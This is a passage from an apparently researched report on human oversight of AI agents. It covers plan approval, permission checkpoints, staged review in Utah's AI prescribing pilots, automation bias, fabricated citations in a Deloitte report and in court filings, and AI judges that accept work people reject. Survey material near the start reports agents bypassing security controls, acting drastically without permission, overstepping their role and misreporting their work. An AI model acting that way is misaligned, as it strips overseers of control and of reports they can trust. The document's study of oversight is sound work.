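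The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, of whom 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. When asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Each participant then rated five short scenarios, and in 187 of the 365 ratings, the participant had experienced that kind of failure before. A manager may therefore hear about many more problems if she describes particular ones and asks her team about each than if she just asks whether their agents cause problems.

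Participants expected the most serious failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a drastic step without asking, to be the hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Nobody tested whether they would actually spot these failures. People can't report failures they never noticed, so the true number of experiences was probably higher than the 187 reported.

When asked what they would do differently in future, participants most often said they would change the instruction (36% of answers). The answers also depended on the type of failure. People proposed restricting an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its role, and checking its work by hand if it had misreported what it did. One participant whose agent had changed too much discarded all its changes, redid the small fix by hand, and now reads a list of the differences between the old and new files instead of trusting the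 agent's account.

### Approving a plan

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent has done any work based on it. Many agents can show a plan and wait for approval. The procurement manager might see that the agent intends to "add up the minimum purchases for 2026 to 2028", and she could remove 2026 in a few seconds. She can also change the sources, the order of the steps or the form of the result.

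People seem to take plans seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it.

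An agent may not follow an approved plan. Departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5% of the failures in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data. A plan can also be too long to review properly. One user spent a long time on a plan in which the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed. If the manager and the agent both overlook the missing schedule, the agent can propose a plan without it and the manager can approve it.

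Research on planning jointly with agents, or "co-planning", supports showing people the plan before work begins, according to Mittal and colleagues. They go further and propose an interactive dry run, in which the user previews and corrects the whole workflow before it runs. For a contract summary, the preview could be a page of headings with the figures left blank. A manager would probably notice an unwanted row for 2026 sooner on that page than in a description of the steps.

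### Pausing before irreversible steps

At a checkpoint, the person sees the action the agent proposes, such as sending a letter to a supplier or overwriting a file, and can allow it, block it or ask for something else.

Checkpoints lose their value if there are too many. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users' settings support Anthropic's interpretation. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most subscribers. It goes back to asking the user after blocking three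 actions in a row or twenty in one session.

Alternatively, people could approve only the few actions that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns with around ten actions each. If the same share of those were irreversible, a person would get about one approval request every three sessions, instead of up to 40 per session.

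Reversible steps can lead to permanent harm. If an AI agent writes a wrong total, say €800,000, into a draft, it doesn't pause for approval because the mistake is easy to undo. It pauses only before emailing the draft, when the manager is deciding whether to send it rather than checking the total. A checkpoint before an irreversible step works best if the screen shows the important contents as well as the action.

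### Answering questions and interrupting

Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%.

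Answering an agent's question can prevent a lot of wasted work, but the agent can ask only about the gaps it has found. The wording of the question can also narrow the discussion. If the agent asks whether to show the total in euros or pounds, the manager may answer "pounds" without noticing that it is the wrong total. She can say more than the question requires, for example that the figure is for the 2027 budget.

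Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still ask at the wrong moments. In the Reddit data, users complained more about AI acting without permission (4.2% of failures) than about it asking unnecessarily (1.2%).

A person who interrupts an AI agent has to notice the problem herself. She usually sees a running log of the files it opens and the commands it runs, and she can stop the agent, correct it and let it continue. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% came from a change in requirements.

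Experienced Claude Code users manually approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with around 750. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. At four turns a session, the higher rate is roughly one interruption every three sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The pattern could also arise because people who were uncomfortable with this way of working stopped using the product before their 750th session. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the automated check became the default.

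Interrupting fails when nobody is watching or the log is too hard to follow. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to react, and the longest ran for over 45 minutes, a long time to watch a log. Mittal and colleagues recommend grouping an agent's actions under the user's goals instead of chronologically. The procurement manager could then look under "amounts still to pay" and see at once that the agent was adding up the 2026 amounts. Stopping an agent halfway can also leave work half-finished, such as a contract file with 30 of its 60 rows in the new order.

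The person also has to know the subject well enough to redirect the work. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% of those by users whom a model rated as novices at the task still ended in success verifiable from the record, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement in outcomes came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough. These differences are probably somewhat inflated, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and sessions with good user corrections are also more likely to succeed.

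### Starting afresh

Sometimes the best correction is to start a new conversation with one complete instruction. Models do worse when requirements arrive in pieces, as Laban and Hayashi found, partly because they build on their own early guesses. If the procurement manager has mentioned the budget, the cut-off date and the missing schedule in three separate messages, putting all three in the first message of a new session may work better than sending a fourth correction.

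When a user starts over in a new session, she can change everything before the agent starts, including the files. She can also check whether her instruction is complete. But she loses any good work from the old session unless she attaches it, and she has to review the new output from the beginning. If she never worked out why the first attempt failed, the new instruction may have the same gap.

### How the work changes for reviewers

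Correcting AI work can be a skilled job or a dull one. Armstrong and Shah studied more than twenty companies and found them using generative AI for three kinds of problem. Some wanted to relieve bottlenecks, where many small tasks kept workers from more valuable ones. Others had work that needed input from several specialists, and used a model to predict what those specialists would say. Still others wanted to help beginners perform as if they had more experience.

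The resulting supervisory jobs varied in quality. Some tools left people with the tedious task of reading generated content. Others required them to interpret information and troubleshoot, which takes more skill and holds their attention better. Armstrong and Shah see the same range in older kinds of supervision. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have jobs widely considered interesting and well paid, while workers who oversee automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those posts.

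The four responses to a fault help explain the difference. Someone who can only accept or reject the AI's work has a monotonous job and learns little from it, while someone who can trace a fault to a missing requirement, change the instruction and see the result needs to understand both the work and its purpose. The companies differed a lot in how they introduced the tools, which Armstrong and Shah take as evidence that management has much of the say in which kind of job people get. But their study covers early experiments and doesn't establish which kind will be more common.

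Beginners gain the most from a model's apparent experience, but Anthropic's data suggest they are also the least able to rescue the work when it goes wrong.

### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can start by checking every output and check fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah took this approach in October 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system proposes a treatment. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser said that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin.

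The company described three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This lasts at least eight weeks.
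3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and relaxes certain rules for a company, but doesn't endorse the company's use of AI. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also sends the state monthly reports.

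Between the first and second stages, the physicians move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop," in Baum and Laux's terms. They still look at every case, but their corrections come after the patient has the prescription. This delay is easier to justify for an acne cream than for a drug that can do serious harm within a week. An office could apply the same reasoning to contract summaries and review them a week later, as long as the finance director won't use them to set his budget before then.

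Utah had already used this approach for prescription renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a system from Doctronic that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system's output generally matched physicians' judgments. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians judged it, so the state has started an independent review.

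The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the consumer group Public Citizen sent before the acne pilot began, warns that these stages lead to human review that is "episodic rather than continuous". This accurately describes the pilot's last stage. Whether such intermittent review is acceptable depends largely on how much the early stages can establish about the system's mistakes.

### What a clean sample can rule out

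Suppose a physician reviews *n* prescriptions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians often ask which rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases reviewed without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
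|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred correct prescriptions would be good evidence that the system's error rate is below 10%, but they wouldn't rule out a rate of 2%. The pilot's 95% target allows five disagreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Not every disagreement is an AI error, since physicians also disagree with each other.

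Rare harms are much harder to exclude. If the treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients. It is sensible to stop if a serious adverse event occurs, but the absence of one provides little evidence about risks this small.

The monthly 10% sample is good at finding common problems but poor at finding isolated ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%. Five clean monthly samples of 100 cases each would be as informative as one clean sample of 500, provided the system stays the same. If the company updates the model, the earlier samples become weaker evidence.

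The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she misses one in five, 100 cases in which she finds no errors rule out only error rates above about 3.7%. Another assumption is that errors are equally likely for every patient. If the system makes mistakes mainly with a skin condition that 2% of patients have, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it.

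Reviewing every side effect and every case passed to a clinician makes up for some of this, because problems are more likely in these cases. It doesn't help with errors that cause no visible reaction. For example, a patient who gets a useless cream may simply cancel her subscription.

Most offices have far fewer cases than a prescribing service. If the procurement manager checks the summaries of all 60 supplier contracts and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 5%, and she would need about 300 clean summaries to lower that upper limit to 1%. She may never have enough contracts to rely on sampling to find rare mistakes. She could still save time by checking the amounts in every summary, because mistakes there are expensive, and checking the other details in only a sample.

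## Why human reviewers miss errors

Checking a sample of a model's work reveals its error rate only if the reviewer notices the errors, and reviewers often don't. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In epocrates' summary of the results, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians didn't adequately correct the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

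### Automation bias and its origins

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. An auditor makes an error of commission if she copies a wrong delivery date from an agent's summary, and an error of omission if she overlooks a customer's right of return because the summary doesn't mention it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro's physicians missed most of the wrong and missing content, catching about a quarter to a third of each.

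The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly concerned industrial plants. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator has to monitor it and step in when it fails, but no longer gets the practice that maintained the skills needed to step in. Bainbridge also noted that people can't keep watching closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

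Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their argument, people rely too much on automation because of how they divide their attention. Busy reviewers give most of their attention to whatever seems to need it, and a system that is usually right seems to need little. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Telling staff to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough.

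### Checking without finding the fault

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked how 36 people reviewed six short Python programs written by a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote two correct programs, two that visibly failed the supplied tests, and two that passed the tests despite a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

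They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at four or five out of five. Most of them had tried to check:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
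| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest drop is between running any check and running a relevant one. In 23 cases, people ran only a generic check, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could test it on many charges without refunds and see nothing wrong, whereas a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error because the balance should have been zero.

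Comparing every figure in a contract summary with the PDF is a generic check, and it won't reveal a missing schedule. To find the omission, a procurement manager has to ask what could be wrong with this particular summary.

A manager can't judge a check by the reviewer's confidence, since participants were similarly confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

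Fluent writing may make errors even harder to notice. A reviewer who reads a muddled paragraph by a junior colleague may suspect that the colleague misunderstood the contract, but a model can describe a misread clause as smoothly as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

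Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but even experts miss many. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that assigns its most enthusiastic AI users to review AI work may therefore be choosing people for the wrong skill.

Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists who classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share they rated correctly:

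| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The results show how strongly advice can sway an expert, but not how often a real system would mislead one.

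### When a better model lets more errors through

An escaped error is a mistake that is still in the work after review. The share of outputs with such a mistake depends on both the model and the reviewer:

escaped-error rate = error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a model gets 20% of contract summaries wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the faulty ones. The finance director then receives a faulty summary 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.10). The company switches to a model that gets only 5% wrong, but the reviewer now rarely finds an error, pays less attention and catches only half. The director then receives a faulty summary 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.50), even though the new model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

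These numbers are illustrative. More errors get through with the new model only if the share the reviewer misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In this example, the same number would get through as before if the reviewer caught 60% of the new model's errors.

Reviewers pay less attention when a better model makes errors rarer, but this may cancel only part of the model's benefit. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. But because targets were so much rarer, the share of all images with a missed target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%.

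Dissanayake and colleagues found a steeper drop. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a single success can be enough to make reviewers relax.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, even if they are just as careful, because the remaining errors tend to be harder to see.

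Checking less as models improve can even be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time that checking takes against the harm an error would do. If *k* is the average time needed to find an error, *c* the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing one before release, she will let errors through at the rate:

*k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If it takes five minutes to find an error, ten hours to deal with one that escapes and ten minutes to repair one that's caught, the rate is about 0.85%. The formula doesn't include the model's error rate. By Lijo's equations, the reviewer would spend about 16 minutes checking each summary from the 20% model and about nine minutes on each from the 5% model, and errors would remain in the same share of summaries from both. The better model saves her time but doesn't improve the result until its error rate falls below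 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

This assumes that she knows how often the model is wrong. If she thinks the model that errs 20% of the time errs only 2% of the time, she checks for about four minutes and lets through ten times as many errors, or 8.5%. Real behaviour is certainly messier, but the calculation shows how an outdated or exaggerated idea of a model's reliability can let many more errors through.

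### Experiments with wrong answers

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and designed one business problem to mislead the AI model, GPT-4. A spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of consultants without AI got the problem right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

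The consultants with AI were also faster, by about 25% on tasks that suited the model. Lijo points out that they may have trusted the model too much, or may have had little reason to check carefully because a wrong answer in an experiment has no real consequences.

Press reports about "cognitive surrender" come from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The two Wharton School researchers use the term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that tempt people into an intuitive but wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the results were:

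| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's harm than how often people followed its wrong answers. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time, but more than half the people without a chatbot also got the puzzles wrong, and many probably chose the same tempting answer. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

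A reviewer who can't verify something should say so rather than approve it, and AI advice seems to make this less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. In the first experiment, participants answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI and to 6% when they could consult it.

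In another of the experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% with AI, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People also stopped admitting ignorance when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. Reviewers are in a similar position because the draft is always on the screen.

Neither team tested professionals on their own work, and both made the AI wrong far more often than a company would tolerate. The experiments show what tends to happen once someone sees a wrong answer, but not how often that happens in an office.

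### When people resist, and when working together helps

People don't always accept wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In a trial in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

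Reviewers also make errors by rejecting good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of 50 physicians, tested whether a language model improved their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so they could have improved a lot by relying on it more.

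*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions.

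A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI. If so, human correction of factual errors will become less useful in areas where models come to outperform reviewers. The meta-analysis covers research published up to mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI, so it can't show how many areas have already reached that point. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes more recent evidence that clinicians with language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the effects vary and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

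In these experiments, the person and the AI also have the same information. A procurement manager who knows about the 2027 budget, when the model does not have that information, can improve a summary even if the model reads contracts better than she does.

### Too much to read and too little practice

A model can produce work much faster than anyone can check it. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe colleagues who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang estimate that authors used to do about 80% of the work on a report and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have now reversed. Their evidence is a panel discussion with practitioners, so the percentages are impressions rather than measurements.

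At 30 minutes per report, one person could produce 16 in an eight-hour day, but a reviewer who needs three hours for each would finish fewer than three. According to Tate and Yang, reviewers sometimes have to "let it go".

Some of the AI output that reviewers read is unnecessary. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and the unneeded ones added to their workload.

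Time pressure makes people worse at correcting errors even when they suspect one. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72% and 75%), but when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one. Across the three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and found the correct one about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under time pressure.

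Skills may also fade, as Bainbridge predicted. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced the system and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The AI also analysed images instead of writing text, but an auditor who reads only summaries of contracts could lose skill in a similar way.

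New reviewers may never learn to catch errors. Tate and Yang worry that overloaded experts will resign while companies hire fewer juniors, and that the experts' less experienced replacements will approve AI work more readily.

### Errors that reached clients and courts

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

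Deloitte's reviewers missed errors in the sources of a client report. Rudge caught them because he knew the field well enough to doubt that his colleague had written a book cited in the report. In October, Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors, and the government said the recommendations still stood.

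A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the brief, which cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that the lawyer who signed hadn't read any of the cases. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

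Many similar cases have followed. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 by late 2025, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The database counts only the fabrications that someone noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain one.

Sometimes several reviewers miss the same fabrication. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed non-existent citations without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Reviewers at leading conferences have also missed fabricated references in papers. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) mentions a leading law firm that cited invented case law.

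In finance, the evidence comes mainly from people's own suspicions. Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, surveyed users of its products for a report in September 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". Macabacus could benefit from concern about errors. The survey also measures beliefs, not confirmed errors, so the 62% doesn't show how often errors escape review.

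The survey found that AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff. This could mean that senior staff are appropriately sceptical, or that juniors pass on work too readily.

### Testing the countermeasures

**Planted errors.** Armstrong and Shah's suggestion that employers plant errors at random has some experimental support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw their results after the first three programs, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain part of the gain. Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The experiment can't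 show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

Money alone seems to help less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people who had AI available, accuracy rose from 10% without these incentives to 17% with them, still below the 28% that people achieved with neither AI nor payments.

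Planting errors also lets a company measure the share of errors its reviewers miss, which it needs to calculate its escaped-error rate. Suppose a manager plants 20 wrong figures in a batch of summaries, and the reviewer finds 12 of them, or 60%, along with six real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the batch probably contained about ten real errors, and four escaped. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The manager also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the summaries.

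In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation, including having them decide before they saw it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so employees may look for ways around them.

A reviewer who judges independently is also less likely to miss the same things as the AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). A reviewer who starts from the AI's draft loses some of that independence.

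Doing everything twice would use up much of the time the AI saves. A procurement manager could instead estimate the outstanding amount before she opens the summary. If she expects about €800,000 and reads €1.2 million, she has a reason to investigate.

A rule requiring someone to open every case cited in a legal brief would catch invented cases, if people followed it. It would be less effective at catching misdescriptions of real cases, unless the lawyer also read the relevant passages.

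There is a stronger case for making sources easy to check than for simply requiring a check. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A summary that links each amount to the clause it came from is therefore likely to help more than a paragraph about how the model reached that amount. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error halves the escaped-error rate.

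A required check can give false reassurance if it tests the wrong thing. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant assumed that a program was correct because it had passed the mandatory tests, although the instructions had warned that the tests were incomplete.

Some professions cap how much one person may review. US rules, for example, allow a laboratory worker to screen no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. The evidence for a similar limit on AI-generated documents is indirect, coming from Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention and from the effect of Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit. Neither establishes how many contract summaries a person can check well in a day. A company could find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in the first hour and in the fifth.

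## Whether AI can check AI work

A company with too few attentive reviewers could have a second model check the first model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, experts needed more than an hour on average to compare a model's deliverable with a professional's. An AI grader is much faster and cheaper, and the speed is a large part of its appeal.

A second model can criticise a draft so that the first model can improve it, or decide whether a deliverable is fit to use. A model that finds only half the faults is still useful as a critic, because the next version should have fewer, but if it decides whether the work is fit to use, the faults it misses go to the client.

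### Improving a draft

The Center for AI Safety used a critic in its 2026 runs of the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects:

1. A worker agent gets the client's brief and files and produces a deliverable.
2. An independent critic agent opens the deliverable, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the deliverable in response to the critic's objections.
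4. The agents repeat the last two steps until the critic is satisfied or the project reaches its budget.

The Center added the critic because worker agents tended to rate their own work too highly. It found the critic loop especially useful and reports that the loop turns extra spending into better deliverables. But the Center gives no scores for the same models without a critic, so the size of the gain is unclear.

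OpenAI tested a simpler kind of check, in which GPT-5 inspected its own work. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to check its deliverables rigorously and to convert files into images to inspect their layout. The share of agents that looked at their work rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares that had affected more than half of the PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work only five percentage points more often. These were favourable conditions for a self-check, because formatting was the main reason GPT-5 lost to professionals and anyone who opened the files could see the errors.

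An AI critic may approve work that a client would reject. The Center set its budgets to keep too many projects from hitting the limit, so most loops presumably ended because the critic found no more problems. Human evaluators still rejected about 84% of Fable 5's projects.

### Deciding whether work is fit to use

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators. It built an automated judge, an agent that opened both the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the work of four older systems, and the Center set the judge's pass mark to match that rate. It then ran the judge on two newer models:

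| Model | Human acceptance rate | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, these rates mean that the judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, a manager who sent clients everything the judge accepted would be sending about 28 deliverables that people had rejected.

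GPT-5.5's redesigned bathroom shows why the judge was too lenient. A judge can't tell from the picture that it came from an image generator or that the actual 3D model was malformed. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst. The Center therefore thinks an AI judge has the same limitations as the agents it grades.

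The judge was much better at ranking models. Its ranking closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. A company could use such a judge to compare two models or to choose the best of several drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at a task, though even the best attempt can be unusable.

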